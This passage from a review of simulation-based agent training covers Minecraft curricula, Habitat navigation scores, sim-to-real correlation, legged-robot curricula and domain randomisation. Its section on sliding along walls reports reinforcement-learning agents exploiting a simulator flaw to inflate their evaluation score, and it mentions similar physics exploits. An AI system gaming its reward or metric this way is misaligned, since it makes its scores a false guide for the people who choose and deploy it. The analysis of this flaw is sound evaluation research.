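A curriculum can replace some of the guidance that recordings provide. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained a Minecraft agent on "Simon Says", a task in which the agent has to obtain the item named in an instruction. Their curriculum favours items with high learning progress, which they define as a change in the agent's probability of success.

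For example, suppose that over the last stretch of training, the agent's success rate stayed at 95% for planks and 0% for diamonds but rose from 20% to 35% for stone pickaxes. The curriculum would give the agent more practice at stone pickaxes until that success rate levelled off, then move on to another item. Unlike with Avalon's rule, the designers don't have to rank the tasks by difficulty or choose a target success rate. If the measure counts falls as well as rises, the curriculum also returns to tasks that the agent is forgetting.

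But a task on which the agent has never succeeded shows no progress, so the curriculum doesn't favour it. Kanitscheider and colleagues added an exploration bonus for obtaining new items within an episode, whatever the instruction was. This improved performance, which rose further when they limited the bonus to items the agent couldn't yet obtain reliably. With the learning-progress curriculum and this adjusted bonus, the agent learned much more efficiently and performed far better than when it practised all items equally often.

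Progress is also hard to measure because estimates of success rates are noisy. If the agent succeeds half the time, an estimate from 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 16 points, as large as the improvement in the stone pickaxe example. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise but makes the curriculum respond more slowly.

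*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) had earlier compared an automatic curriculum with a schedule set by hand, which the Avalon study did not do. The agent had to reach a target in a small Minecraft maze, and the five tasks progressed from one room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. Training only on the hardest task produced no progress, and training on an equal mixture of all five produced slow progress. The automatic curriculum did about as well as the manual one, and its main advantage here was that nobody had to work out the schedule's timings.

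### Comparing the diamond results

The main results differ in nearly every respect that could affect how often an agent succeeds:

| System | Human recordings or knowledge | Steps in the game | Controls | Episode limit | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL main track, 2019–2021 | Up to 60 million recorded steps | 8 million | Single-action crafting | 15 min | None |
| MineRL open track winner, 2021 | Hand-designed actions and rewards | 2.5 billion | 20 chosen actions | 15 min | 21% of episodes |
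| VPT | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours with actions | 16.8 billion | Mouse and keyboard | 10 min | Almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 | None | 100 million | Single-action crafting, easier block breaking | 30 min | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours with actions | None in training | Mouse and keyboard | 60 min | Some |

VPT's success rate is about 50 times DreamerV3's, but it also learned from videos and had 168 times as much practice in the game. Hafner and colleagues point out that DreamerV3 trained on one graphics processor for nine days, while VPT used 720 for the same time. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the 720 processors trained a larger imitation model than the one that later found diamonds, but DreamerV3 still used far less computation.

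The number of consecutive attacks needed to break a block greatly affects exploration. If a log takes 60, a policy that attacks 90% of the time completes a given run of 60 with a probability of only 0.2%, and one that attacks 99% of the time does so with a probability of 55%. The agent therefore has to attack almost without interruption before it gets regular rewards. If a log took only six attacks, even an agent that attacked half the time would succeed in one run out of 64. DreamerV3's success therefore doesn't show that it could have learned with VPT's controls.

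Results for PPO and a variant of it confirm how much depends on the setup. PPO found no diamonds in 100 million steps in DreamerV3's environment. With 20 hand-picked actions, a more elaborate reward and 2.5 billion frames, it found them in 21% of episodes. VPT's reinforcement learning algorithm, the PPO variant, earned almost no reward when trained from scratch with mouse and keyboard controls. DreamerV3 clearly beat PPO when both had the same environment and number of steps, so PPO's 21% against DreamerV3's 0.4% doesn't show that PPO is the better algorithm.

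None of the agents that practised in the game learned from a reward for diamonds alone. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 5% of its value. A diamond many thousands of steps away would have almost no influence on an agent looking for its first tree, so the agent also needed rewards for earlier items. These rewards can also encourage behaviour that makes later items harder to get. Baker and colleagues note that the quickest way to collect stone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent then has no table for making a stone pickaxe.

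The most reliable conclusions come from comparisons within a study. In VPT's control experiments, agents using the same algorithm and a mouse and keyboard found diamonds regularly if they had learned from recordings, and earned almost no reward if they hadn't. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can find diamonds without recordings if the controls are easier and it gets rewards along the way. Separating the effect of the recordings from that of the controls would require training DreamerV3 with a mouse and keyboard, or VPT with DreamerV3's controls, while keeping the rewards and the amount of practice the same.

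### Success from recordings and exploration

The diamonds Dreamer 4 collected are good evidence of its ability, because it was tested in the real game and in new worlds. It could not have learned from recordings where the trees and ore were in those worlds, and it had to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

Dreamer 4's success leaves open whether it could have discovered the chain for itself. The players in the recordings already knew that a furnace turns ore into iron, and the prompts set the order of the tasks. Dreamer 4 had to search each world for materials but didn't have to work out which ones it needed. One could test this by removing all footage of smelting from the recordings and checking whether the agent still learned to make iron. The VPT results give some reason to doubt that it would, since an agent that had seen videos of smelting but was very unlikely to try it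 never learned it through practice.

DreamerV3's result is much stronger evidence of exploration than results that rely on recorded play, because the agent had to learn how to get each item by trial and error. Its designers still helped by choosing which items to reward.

More recent agents raise a similar question. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that completed the game by killing the Ender Dragon, a much longer task than finding a diamond. It also mentions two community projects that killed the dragon, one with a Claude Opus 5 agent that used 37 high-level tools and the other in a fixed world set to "Peaceful" difficulty. Language models were probably trained on many Minecraft guides, so these agents didn't have to discover the chain of prerequisites by playing. Their success demonstrates planning and execution, but it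 is weak evidence that they could discover the rules of an unfamiliar game.

Other work from 2026 still uses diamonds as a goal. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) combines a world model, reinforcement learning and imitation in one controller, and uses the MineRL task, with 500 test episodes in unseen worlds. *EviCraft* (2026) measures how much an agent's access to information affects its progress. It runs six models in matched worlds under two conditions, with their knowledge of the world coming either from what they perceive or from the game's loaded state. Its 22 milestones include diamonds and diamond pickaxes.

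*EviCraft* credits an agent with a milestone if it reaches that milestone or any later one, because players can sometimes skip steps by finding items in village chests. This makes the milestones a less exact record of what an agent has done, but it hardly affects the diamond results. An agent got credit for a diamond without holding one in only one of 600 runs.

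## Habitat: navigation scores and a flaw in the simulator

Habitat's agents stand in for robots, so a high score is also a prediction about how a robot would do in a real building. In Minecraft, researchers only ask agents to master the game, so a quirk in its physics is part of the task. In 2020, a group of researchers tested whether Habitat scores predicted how robots would perform and found that agents had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator.

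*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a platform that Facebook AI Research built with several universities. The platform loads 3D scans of real homes, offices and other buildings. It can draw several thousand images a second in a single thread, and more than 10,000 when several processes share a graphics processor.

### Point goals and path lengths

In point-goal navigation, the agent starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point such as "5 m north and 10 m east of here". It has no map. It sees colour or depth images, and an idealised sensor called GPS+Compass measures exactly how far it has moved and turned since the start. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. The agent succeeds only if it chooses to stop within 20 cm of the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues,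 2018) had recommended requiring a deliberate stop, so that an agent can't succeed by reaching the goal by chance without recognising it.

They also proposed the score that most of this research uses, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{S_1 e_1 + S_2 e_2 + \dots + S_N e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = \min\left(1,\; \frac{l_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test episodes, and $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The efficiency of the route, $e_i$, is the shortest distance to the goal, $l_i$, divided by the distance the agent travelled, $p_i$, and can't exceed 1. Suppose the shortest path is 10 m in each of four episodes. The agent walks 10 m in the first, 12.5 m in the second and 20 m in the third, and fails the fourth. The episodes contribute 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the SPL is 0.575, although the success rate is 75%. Anderson and colleagues expected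 0.5 to be a good score in a complex building the agent had never seen.

SPL has some known weaknesses. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that it doesn't penalise turning on the spot. Walking an extra metre reduces the score to 0.67 on a 2 m route but only to 0.95 on a 20 m route, so scores from datasets with different route lengths aren't comparable. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that SPL favours tight turns around obstacles, even when a real robot would be faster taking a wider curve. SPL is still commonly used, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric.

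### Near-perfect scores

Learned agents did worse than classical programs that build a map and plan a route when trained for 5 million steps, but better when trained for 75 million. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained agents for 2.5 billion steps, equivalent to 80 years at one step a second, in under three days. They used a version of PPO designed to run on many machines. Each of 64 graphics processors collected experience in its own copies of the simulator, and all of them then combined their updates to the shared policy. Some buildings were slow to load and run, so the system stopped the slowest workers from collecting more experience once most of the others had finished.

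The best agent had an SPL of 0.969 on the validation buildings and 0.948 on the test buildings, where it reached 98% of its goals. It had not trained in any of these buildings. Performance reached 90% of its peak after 100 million steps, but kept improving until at least a billion.

Wijmans and colleagues describe the task as essentially solved for an agent with GPS+Compass, which supplies a perfect position, as no real sensor does indoors. An agent with only a colour camera scored 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. Agents with GPS+Compass also used their vision. On routes of 20–25 m, a blind one scored about 0.3, compared with 0.95 for one that could see depth.

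The agent earned a reward for getting closer to the goal, minus 0.01 per step. At the end of each episode, it also received 2.5 times its SPL. It therefore trained directly on the evaluation score, and would also benefit from any mistake in how the simulator calculated it.

### A real room and its replica

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether a policy that beats another in Habitat also beats it on a real robot. They used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 m room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts of increasing difficulty, scanned each with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Because the real and simulated tests used the same room, a difference in scores could not come from one building being harder than another.

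The researchers also matched the simulated agent's size and camera to the robot's. A laser scanner, accurate to about 7 cm, replaced the perfect position sensor. Each turn was 30 degrees instead of 10 because frequent stopping and starting made the robot's position estimate worse.

The nine policies had each trained with DD-PPO for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings from the Gibson dataset, and none had seen the room. They differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used during training. Each policy attempted five routes in each of three layouts, three times per route, which makes 405 runs with the robot and 405 in simulation. The robot's runs took 40.5 hours, while testing in simulation takes less than a minute.

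To compare the two sets of results, Kadian and colleagues defined the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages over all $n$ policies, then

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})(r_i - \bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar{r})^2}}$$

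This is the Pearson correlation, with one data point per policy. It is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and about 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation, the SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and 0.18 for success. Among the 36 possible pairs of the nine policies, there were 9 in which the policy with the higher SPL in simulation had the lower SPL on the robot. The SRCC for success was low partly because of a ceiling effect. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success rates on the robot varied widely.

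### Sliding along walls

When Kadian and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that agents were using collisions to take shortcuts. An agent touching a wall would choose to move forward into it. In Habitat, the agent then slid along the wall and stopped further on, whereas a real LoCoBot stops when its bump sensor touches something. The simulator recorded the distance travelled as a straight line from the start of the move to its end, even if that line passed through the wall.

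Suppose a slide takes the agent 12 cm along a wall and then 12 cm around the corner at its end. The agent has moved 24 cm, but the simulator records only the 17 cm diagonal. The recorded path can even be shorter than the shortest path a robot could follow. SPL doesn't give extra credit for that, because no episode can score more than 1, but the missing distance can cancel out a detour elsewhere in the same episode. Sliding also means the agent doesn't have to back away and turn, so it takes fewer steps and avoids the small penalty for each one.

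This is simulator exploitation, in which the agent gains reward through an error or simplification that is absent from the real task. Sliding was a deliberate feature, which many game engines include because it makes movement smoother for human players. It was also on by default in DeepMind Lab, but it matters less there because nobody used the maze scores to choose a robot.

Testing on held-out buildings could not have revealed the problem, because all the buildings used the same simulator and collision rule. A dataset of recorded robot journeys would not have revealed it either, since a robot that stops on contact never slides. The agents found it because they could push against walls over hundreds of millions of steps.

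Kadian and colleagues mention another example, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which exploited their physics engine to "surf" on top of obstacles. In an older case, simulated creatures were supposed to evolve ways of walking, but some evolved to be tall and fell over in the right direction.

### Testing the remedy

Kadian and colleagues changed Habitat so that agents stop when they hit something. They then tested every combination of sliding on or off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, from none to the full amount in a published model of the LoCoBot. The correlations were highest with sliding off and no movement error. The SRCC rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5.

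These are the SPL scores of all nine policies, with no motor noise in any of the simulated tests:

| Sensor | Training noise | Sliding in training | Real room | Replica, sliding on | Replica, sliding off | Gibson, sliding on | Gibson, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Half | Off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Depth | Full | Off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Depth estimated from colour | Half | Off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
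| Depth estimated from colour | Full | Off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Colour | Half | Off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Colour | Full | Off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Depth | None | On | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Depth estimated from colour | None | On | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Colour | None | On | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Turning sliding off makes sense because the robot can't slide, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and the same room they used to report the correlation, so 0.875 and 0.844 are probably too optimistic. Nine policies is also a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.603, and from 0.5 to 0.97 for 0.875.

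The choice of zero noise is a warning sign, because real motors are noisy. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the noise model may not match their robot. Noise does seem to have helped in training, since with each of the three sensors, the policy trained with full noise did better in the real room than the one trained with half as much.

The last two columns allow a further check, since researchers normally compare agents on datasets like Gibson. The correlation between the policies' Gibson scores and their scores in the real room is 0.74 with sliding on and only 0.24 with sliding off. Turning sliding off therefore made the Gibson scores less predictive of the robot runs, although it made the replica more predictive of them. The main reason is that the three policies trained with sliding did very badly in Gibson without it, but reasonably well in the real room. Gibson's buildings are larger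 and more cluttered than the room, and a robot in them might have struggled just as the simulated agents did, so this result isn't an argument for sliding. But it does show that a high correlation in one room doesn't guarantee that scores in other buildings are predictive.

The three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 in the real room, compared with 0.55 for the other six, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Those three were also trained without noise, so the table can't isolate the effect of sliding. The results do suggest that training in a flawed simulator does not always ruin a policy, and that the flaw harmed the comparison between policies more than their real-world performance.

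### Fidelity, ranking and score

A simulator's fidelity is how closely it resembles the world, and its predictivity is how well results in it predict results outside it. Kadian and colleagues argue that researchers should judge simulators mainly by predictivity, and their zero-noise setting shows that greater fidelity doesn't always bring greater predictivity.

Predictivity covers both which policy is best and how well each policy will score on the robot. If every policy scored exactly 0.3 lower on the robot than in simulation, the SRCC would be 1. The simulator would identify the best policy but would be a terrible guide to whether any of them was good enough to use. The average SPL of the nine policies was 0.57 in the real room, 0.67 in the replica with sliding and 0.52 without. Simulated scores were therefore 0.10 too high on average under the challenge settings and 0.05 too low under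 the new ones. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for surgical robots, reports this average difference separately from the correlation, as the mean bias error.

The ranking can also contain mistakes when the correlation is high. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes a measure of these mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, one takes the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all the policies. Ranking a bad policy above a good one therefore raises the MMRV much more than swapping two nearly equal policies. For the SPL scores in the table, the MMRV falls from about 0.11 with sliding to about 0.04 without it, so most of the remaining mistakes were between similar policies. The best policy on the robot also came first in the replica under both settings,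 though with sliding it led by only 0.01.

Training in a more detailed simulation can even produce policies that work less well on a real robot. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained point-goal policies for four-legged robots in two kinds of simulation. One calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second. The other ignored the legs and moved the robot's body to where its commanded speed would take it, or left it in place if that would cause a collision. In 15 runs on a real Spot robot, the policies from the simple simulation succeeded every time, while those from the detailed simulations succeeded in 40–67% of runs.

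Truong and colleagues attribute the result partly to speed, since the simple simulation ran so much faster that its policies got ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. They also say the policies from the detailed simulation overfitted to its physics. For one robot, success fell from 49.8% to 22.3% when a policy trained in Habitat's detailed physics was moved to a second simulator, even though both used the same physics engine. The simple approach requires a robot that already has a good walking controller, as Spot does. It wouldn't work for learning to walk or to handle objects, because the policy has to learn to deal with the forces involved.

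### Robots in real homes and warehouses

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of system on a harder task, in six homes that none of the systems had seen. The robot had to find an object such as a couch or a toilet, and each kind of system was tested for 60 episodes. The modular system builds a map labelled with objects, uses a learned component to decide where to look next, and plans its route with ordinary software. The classical system is the same except that it always heads for the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end system is a single network that turns images into actions.

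The three systems performed about equally well in simulation, with success rates of 81%, 78% and 77%. In real homes, the modular system succeeded 90% of the time, the classical one 80% and the end-to-end one 23%. Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end system's drop to the difference between simulated and real images, which affects a network that acts directly on images much more than a planner that receives only a map.

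The fall from 77% to 23% is a little misleading, because the figures belong to different policies. Gervet and colleagues first tried four end-to-end policies in one home and its scanned replica. The policy that scored 77% on the simulated benchmark failed all ten of its real episodes. The policy they took to all six homes had scored 48% in simulation but had done best in the real home, with three successes out of ten. The ranking of the four policies in simulation was roughly the reverse of their ranking in reality, though with ten episodes each, this could be partly chance. Chance could also partly explain their finding that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning overfits to the simulator, which is based on one success with fine-tuning against three without.

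Even when a system scores about the same in simulation and in reality, it may fail for different reasons. Five of the modular system's six failures in real homes came from depth sensor errors, which the simulated benchmark did not include. More than half of its failures in simulation came from misidentifying objects, often because the scans were poor, but misidentification caused no failures in the real homes. A developer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have worked on object recognition instead of depth sensing.

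Later results are better for systems that act directly on images, if their image networks were pre-trained on real ones. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning in Habitat to train five policies, each with a different pre-trained image network, to find the place shown in a photograph. The best policy succeeded in nine out of ten episodes in a real apartment. But nobody could have picked it out from the simulator scores, because it and two other policies scored 60% or 61% in a simulated replica of the apartment, while the three scored 90%, 60% and 50% in the apartment itself.

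*Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige et al., 2025) compared training in Habitat with training on recordings from real robots. The policies followed a series of images along indoor routes of 5–25 m. The Habitat policy succeeded in 75% of 63 real runs, and the policy trained on recordings in 44%. However, the Habitat policy had ten times as much data, and with equal amounts it succeeded in only 22%. The Habitat data also differed because the learner sometimes chose its own actions while a program with access to the shortest path supplied the correct ones, so it learned to recover from its own mistakes. A policy trained to copy only the program's own journeys did poorly despite the larger dataset. This fits the tandem experiments, although here the learner imitated an expert and received no rewards.

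Companies now use the same pairing of a real site and its replica. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) built a digital copy of a research centre where the robot maker Idealworks tests its warehouse robots. They trained policies there on a mixture of simulated images and more realistic versions produced by a generative model. This approach is related to domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training. The success rate on the real robot rose from 65.3% with simulation-only training to 91.7% with the mixture. Idealworks's existing, hand-engineered navigation system was still 8.3 points better. The researchers work for Idealworks and for NVIDIA, which makes the simulation tools.

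Collisions have also become a more explicit part of the test. In *RVN-Bench*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) say that many navigation benchmarks neglect collisions, and they present a benchmark based on Habitat 2.0 that makes avoiding them part of the task. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) still cites shortcuts through walls as an example of how policies overfit to a simulator.

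### How well simulated tests predict real ones

Several recent benchmarks report much higher correlations than Habitat's. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a learned simulator, reports 0.989 across eight robot policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for tasks in which a robot picks something up. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports 0.969, but each of its 22 data points is a combination of a robot and a task, whereas Kadian and colleagues had one point per policy.

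That difference can inflate the result. If some tasks are easy and others hard, both in simulation and in reality, the correlation will be high even if the simulator is poor at telling policies apart. For example, Silwal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.895 for robot arms over all combinations of five image networks and four tasks, but their figures give correlations of only 0.66 to 0.79 within each task. Scores from a general benchmark that didn't copy their set-up had a correlation of −0.475 with the real results, which shows how much depends on matching the simulated test to the real one.

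Other researchers have calculated the same coefficient over different kinds of data points. Gervet and colleagues used single episodes, to see whether a policy succeeded and failed on the same ones in simulation and in the real world. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) uses simulated objects. A value of 0.7 means something different in each case, so the coefficients can't be compared without knowing what the data points are.

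*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) avoids some of these problems by testing the same five policies in three simulators. The policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output robot actions. The researchers compared the simulated rankings with 1,115 runs on a real robot arm, under changes such as new lighting or unfamiliar objects. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best. In the best simulator, it rose to 0.875 after they fine-tuned each policy on a small amount of data from that simulator, probably because an unadapted policy can fail just because the simulated images differ from its training images. They warn that too much fine-tuning makes the policies memorise fixed movements, which hides how well they cope with change. With five policies,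 swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the improvement reflects only a few changes in rank.

A check like this requires the slow and expensive robot tests that simulation is supposed to replace. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that turns videos of robots into simulated scenes, therefore directly compared simulated and real results on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and one failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but three policies on one task are too few to show whether the benchmark ranks policies correctly on its other tasks.

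## Walking robots: physics engines and learned simulators

Truong and colleagues could ignore the legs in their simulation, but a policy learning to walk needs a simulator that models the forces on the feet. If those forces are wrong, the real robot may fall over, so legged locomotion is a strict test of training in simulation.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, to follow speed and direction commands over rough ground. Fifty times a second, the policy receives measurements of the robot's motion, its joints and the height of the ground at 108 points around it, and outputs a target position for each joint. The physics engine, the program that calculates movement and contact forces, ran on the same graphics card as the learning algorithm and simulated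 4,096 robots at once.

All the robots shared one policy. Each took 24 time steps, about half a second of walking, and then PPO updated the policy using their combined experience. After 1,500 updates, each robot had practised for 12 simulated minutes, and all of them together for 34 days. This took less than 20 minutes of real time, compared with 82 to 120 hours for earlier policies that also used measurements of the terrain. With the amount of data per update fixed, adding still more robots made performance drop sharply, because each robot contributed too few consecutive time steps.

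### A curriculum for thousands of robots

The simulated ground is made up of squares 8 m across, with terrain such as slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Each type of terrain has several levels of difficulty, with stairs and obstacles increasing from 5 cm to 20 cm high and slopes from flat to 25 degrees. A robot starts in the centre of a square with a random command, and an episode lasts up to 20 seconds. If the robot walks past the edge of its square, it moves up a level. If it covers less than half the distance that its commanded speed requires, it moves down.

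For example, suppose the command is to walk at 0.3 m/s straight towards the nearest edge, 4 m away. At that speed the robot should cover 6 m in 20 seconds. It moves up if it gets past 4 m, moves down if it covers less than 3 m, and otherwise stays at the same level. At 0.4 m/s or faster, a robot that doesn't reach the edge moves down. Below 0.2 m/s, a robot that follows its command perfectly can't reach the edge in time, so it never moves up.

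A robot that moves up a level after every success and down a level after every failure will settle near the level where it succeeds half the time. Avalon's rule also settles at a success rate of one half, but only as an average over a range of difficulties. Here, each robot practises near the limit of what the policy can do. A robot that completes the top level restarts at a random one, so that the policy remains able to handle easier terrain.

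The robots' positions also show how training is going. After 500 updates, the policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs but had trouble climbing stairs and crossing obstacles. After 1,000, robots had reached the hardest level of every terrain type. With the curriculum on, reward would have been a poor guide to progress, as with StreetLearn's growing goal distances, so Rudin and colleagues switched the curriculum off when they compared different numbers of robots.

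In simulation, the finished policy climbed 20 cm steps at 0.75 m/s almost every time. The real robot also walked up and down stairs and got over obstacles. Errors in the ground map it builds from laser scans made it less stable, mostly at high speed, so the researchers limited it to 0.6 m/s. They show the robot's results on video but give no success rate. The experiment shows that a policy trained in 20 minutes can work on a real robot, but it doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap.

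Researchers still use much the same method. *PUMA* (2026) trains a robot to jump gaps and cross stepping stones with 2,048 simulated copies on one graphics card, and widens the gaps as training goes on. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) still counts an attempt as a success if the robot covers a set distance, but it also trains some robots on terrain types where recent success has been low. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses terrain and speed commands by learning progress, like the Minecraft "Simon Says" curriculum. Its policy ran on a real ANYmal D robot.

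To define these terrain levels, someone must know which ground is harder. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) instead generates tasks from maps of irregular ground with no obvious order of difficulty, and matches them to the current policy. It reports a 56.3% higher success rate than training without a curriculum. On the hardest tasks, it did 18.5% better than a hand-designed curriculum, which suggests that adapting to the policy can help beyond providing an easy start.

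In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) describe training entirely in simulation, mostly with PPO, as a widely used way to produce walking policies. Methods that need less experience, including offline learning, have not yet proved effective for walking. No general method can certify that a policy is safe, so the evidence for its safety comes mainly from running it.

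### Randomising the physics

Rudin and colleagues' simulated robots did not all have the same physics. Each had its own coefficient of friction, between 0.5 and 1.25. Every ten seconds, a push changed the robot's speed by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction, and the simulator added noise to its measurements. This is domain randomisation. If $\lambda$ stands for the simulator's settings and $P$ for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy with the best average return over all the settings:

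$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\left[J_\lambda(\pi)\right]$$

The designers don't have to know the floor's exact friction, as long as the range includes it. But the policy is a compromise. Frey and colleagues note that it isn't tailored to any particular robot or environment, and that some newer policies reduce this problem by estimating the physical settings while they run.

In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a vision network on simulated images to estimate a cube's orientation. Without randomisation, its error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Randomising the lighting, colours and camera positions raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real images to 7.8 degrees, so a test in simulation alone would have ranked the wrong network higher.

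Choosing the ranges by hand is slow, so the team automated it. Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) starts with a single set of physical values, measured from the real hand. It then repeatedly picks one setting, such as friction, and fixes it at the upper or lower end of its current range while the other settings vary at random. The range widens at that end if the policy's average performance is above a high threshold, and narrows if it is below a low one. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 g.

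Akkaya and colleagues compared policies on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long. These are the average numbers of successes, from 500 simulated trials and ten real ones per policy:

| Randomisation | Training time | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
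| ADR, early | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, middle | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest run | Months | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With the same training time, the hand-set ranges did slightly better than ADR in simulation but much worse on the real hand. The comparison is slightly unfair to the manual method, because the team had tuned those ranges for an earlier version of the hardware and simulator and did not retune them. Ranges tuned for one robot can evidently stop working after modest changes to it, since a policy from the earlier project averaged 18.8 successes at the time but only 4.0 on the newer set-up.

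Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning. New policies trained on fixed ranges copied from different stages of an ADR run learned more slowly than policies trained with ADR, and those trained on the widest ranges learned slowest. On the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand made the moves. After a cumulative 13,000 years of simulated experience, the best policy completed a full scramble of 43 moves in two out of ten trials.

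That policy had a recurrent memory and adapted to the physics of each trial. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about four seconds each. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the policy slowed down again and then recovered. A separate network could predict from the memory, with more than 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. A policy with memory can therefore regain some of the performance that a compromise policy loses.

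Randomisation can't be relied on to compensate for simulator errors that fall outside the ranges or that every version of the simulator shares. Varying friction doesn't prepare a robot for ground that collapses under its foot, and adding random motor noise in Habitat would still have let agents slide along walls. Even within the ranges, training maximises average performance, so a policy that fails in 2% of the simulated worlds can score very well and still fall constantly if the real robot resembles the one in any of those worlds. ADR helps with this by testing policies at the ends of each range, but each test sets only one parameter to its limit.

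The hand coped with some things it had not encountered in training, including a rubber glove, fingers tied together and pokes from a plush giraffe, but Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how well. They also found that calibrating the simulator against the real hand improved performance significantly, so the simulator's accuracy still mattered with randomisation.

### A simulator learned from data

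Another way to reduce a simulator's errors is to learn its dynamics from data. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) train a neural network to predict a robot's body measurements. Unlike Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates visible worlds, it produces no images. The network reads the last 32 observations and actions, predicts the next observation, and then uses its own prediction as input for the one after that. Training compares $N = 8$ successive predictions with what really happened:

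$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha^k\left[L_o(o'_{t+k}, o_{t+k}) + L_c(c'_{t+k}, c_{t+k})\right]$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $c$ is extra information such as which feet touch the ground, and a prime marks a prediction. $L_o$ and $L_c$ measure the errors, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of later steps. The common alternative, teacher forcing, gives the network the true previous state at every step, so it gets no training in recovering from its own errors.

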